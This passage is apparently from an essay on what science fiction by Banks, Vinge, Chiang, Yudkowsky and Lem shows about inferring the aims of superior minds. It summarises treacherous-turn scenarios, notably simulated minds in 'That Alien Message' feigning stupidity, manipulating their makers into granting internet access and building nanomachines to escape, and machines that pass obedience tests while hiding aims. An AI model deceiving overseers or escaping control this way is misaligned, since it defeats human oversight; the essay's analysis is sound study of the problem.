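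The reasons of Banks's Minds are never really beyond a human reader. SelfAwarePatterns (2026) finds the Minds just as fallible, petty and emotional as biological people, "just on a much bigger scale". Banks gets round Campbell's objection by having them talk like very clever, rather vain human beings. Their loyalties are hidden by secrecy, which is an observation gap that a reader with access to every message and private thought could close.

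The sphere is different because the Minds can only guess what it wants. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 5* describes the book's premise as the Culture meeting something even more advanced than itself. Banks lets the sphere speak in a short epilogue, where it reports that the locals' reaction shows they aren't ready for contact. The reader learns very little about the standard behind that verdict.

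### Studying minds by what they leave behind

In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), how intelligent a mind can be depends on where in the galaxy it is. The greatest minds, called Powers, exist only in the outermost region, and most ordinary characters live further in. This geography lets Vinge write about superhuman minds while keeping them mostly offstage. He told Strange Horizons in an interview that readers of hard science fiction can often see where an author has added something to keep a story's background intelligible, and his own galaxy is a good example.

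Scholars in the novel study the Powers as a kind of theology. None of them can follow a Power's reasoning, so they rely on occasional messages and visible effects. The limits of this approach become clear when human researchers open an ancient archive and "unknowingly" (SF Encyclopedia, *Vinge, Vernor*) trigger the Blight, which destroys one civilization after another.

One of the novel's twists is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The Skroderiders are plantlike creatures who need mechanical carts to form new memories. Somebody gave the carts to their ancestors long ago, and the riders are grateful. Late in the book the other characters discover that the carts let the Blight take control of any rider it reaches. The riders could not have learned the giver's aims from the ages in which the carts worked perfectly.

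The ending resembles the flooded farm on a much larger scale. The Blight kills another Power, which leaves some of its knowledge in a man called Pham Nuwen. He feels driven to do things he can't fully explain to his companions, and then sets off a device that stops the Blight but also ruins a vast number of inhabited worlds by disabling the technology they depend on. His companions can see what the device prevented, but they can't tell whether a less destructive plan would have worked, and it isn't clear that he can either.

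Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature* (Chiang 2000), never shows its superior minds. The story, which he later renamed "The Evolution of Human Science" (Black Gate, *Birthday Reviews*), is an editorial from a future scientific journal that hasn't received a report of original research for 25 years. The superior minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. They aren't machines, but they share their findings through a digital link that ordinary brains can't use.

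Human scientists have therefore become interpreters. Some decipher cryptic translations of the metahumans' papers into human language. Others take apart metahuman devices to find out how they work, or study metahuman laboratories from a distance, such as a particle collider under the Gobi Desert that emits a puzzling pattern of neutrinos.

People in the story can test some of their guesses about what the metahumans know. For example, experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue matching. They have no such test for what the metahumans want, and the editor interprets their motives charitably, seemingly without noticing. The editorial suggests that a treatment might let ordinary people upgrade their minds gradually, and that this "might not even occur to metahumans" because their advantages make them unaware of human concerns. But the metahumans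 might have thought of it years ago and decided against it, perhaps because they found a danger that humans can't see or because they prefer to stay ahead. All three explanations fit the fact that nobody has offered the treatment.

Chiang's cheerful editor is easy to believe on a first reading, and many readers probably also assume that if a superior mind hasn't helped us, it must have overlooked us. Chiang leaves open whether this is right.

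### Humans as the minds that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humans in the machine's position, in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a sequence timed to make sense only from Earth. It stops after about six weeks, and another sequence arrives ten years later. Scientists work out that each sequence is one frame of a film showing a world with five spatial dimensions. Thousands of years later, humans realise that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock".

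By then the humans are fairly sure that their universe is a simulation on a computer in the creatures' world. To get out, they pretend to be stupid, study their makers' psychology and persuade them to provide internet access. Then they trick somebody into mixing some vials that arrived in the post, and the contents assemble into microscopic machines. This takes three days for the makers and half a billion years for the humans.

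The makers see a slow and harmless pupil, but the reader has followed the pupil's plans from the start. The story describes a treacherous turn from the point of view of the people who carry it out, and most readers will probably side with them.

Readers who assume that the humans will treat the makers decently have surprisingly little reason to in the story itself. The humans worry that the makers' combination of power and stupidity is dangerous, but they never discuss whether the makers mean well, and the story ends without revealing what happens to the makers. These readers are relying on what they think of their own species, which the makers couldn't do. If one of the makers had wondered about the pupil's intentions, its polite and rather dim answers would have been no help.

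Yudkowsky avoids Campbell's problem by using speed. His humans have millions of years to think, but a bright reader could follow every thought they have. The story therefore illustrates an inference gap vividly but shows much less about a concept gap. Whenever anyone in the story tries to build a powerful AI, the hardware melts, and Yudkowsky explains that he needs this rule to keep humans in the plot.

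The step from physics to psychology is the least convincing. The human experts infer that their makers evolved asexually and begin planning how to persuade them. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias objected that facts about a species' eyesight and planet are compatible with many different psychologies, so they aren't enough to work out how to manipulate it. If so, a machine that knew far more physics than we do might still need to watch us for a long time before it understood our priorities. People trying to understand the machine's priorities have the same difficulty and much less brainpower.

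### What these stories are worth as evidence

Some readers think highly of fiction as a guide to the future. nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits Lem, mainly for his non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae*, with anticipating virtual reality, web searches and machine intelligence, along with some of the problems they would bring. The list is impressive, but it is better evidence that Lem was a good forecaster than that stories are good forecasts. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) praises Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* for its "thoughtful extrapolation". Vinge himself thought that extrapolation breaks down once minds greater than ours exist, and that writers can at best approach that point.

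Yudkowsky writes stories himself, but in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence he argued that a film about killer robots provides no evidence about robots, not even weak evidence, because its author made up the events. Bostrom has warned of a "good-story bias", which makes us overestimate how likely a future is if it would be exciting to read about.

Fictional minds also partly reflect the people who write them. In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem says that many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of mankind are his own, expressed "with more emphasis and pathos", though he rejects Golem's view that human emotions are redundant. So a reader who feels that Golem has shown them how a superior mind would see humanity has partly been reading Lem's own views. Norman, in *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, describes Banks's series as a vision of his "personal utopia", which largely explains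 why most Minds are kind. Golem makes a similar point in its last lecture, when it tells its audience that any other creature is "intelligible to you only to the extent to which it can be humanized".

These are good reasons not to take probabilities from stories. A river authority can't estimate how often its machine will hide its aims from five novels and short stories in which superior minds do so. But the authority also has to decide which explanations to consider, and a made-up case can help with that as long as it is coherent. Readers can learn from Golem, without believing it is likely, that a machine might pass every test of obedience and later lose interest in its job. The onlookers at the flooded farm didn't include that possibility in their list of foresight, indifference and mistake.

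Stories can also show readers their own assumptions. Someone who trusts Chiang's editor, or cheers for Yudkowsky's humans, can go back and look for the sentence that justified it. If there isn't one, they brought that belief to the story. A formal model can prove that the evidence fits several accounts equally well, but readers may remember this better if they have just picked one account without noticing.

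This works only if the author leaves the question open and the reader goes back to check. Lem helps by surrounding Golem with people who confidently contradict each other. Someone who reads only Popp's afterword could easily be convinced that Golem was harmless and Annie killed four people, although Popp never saw either machine act that way.
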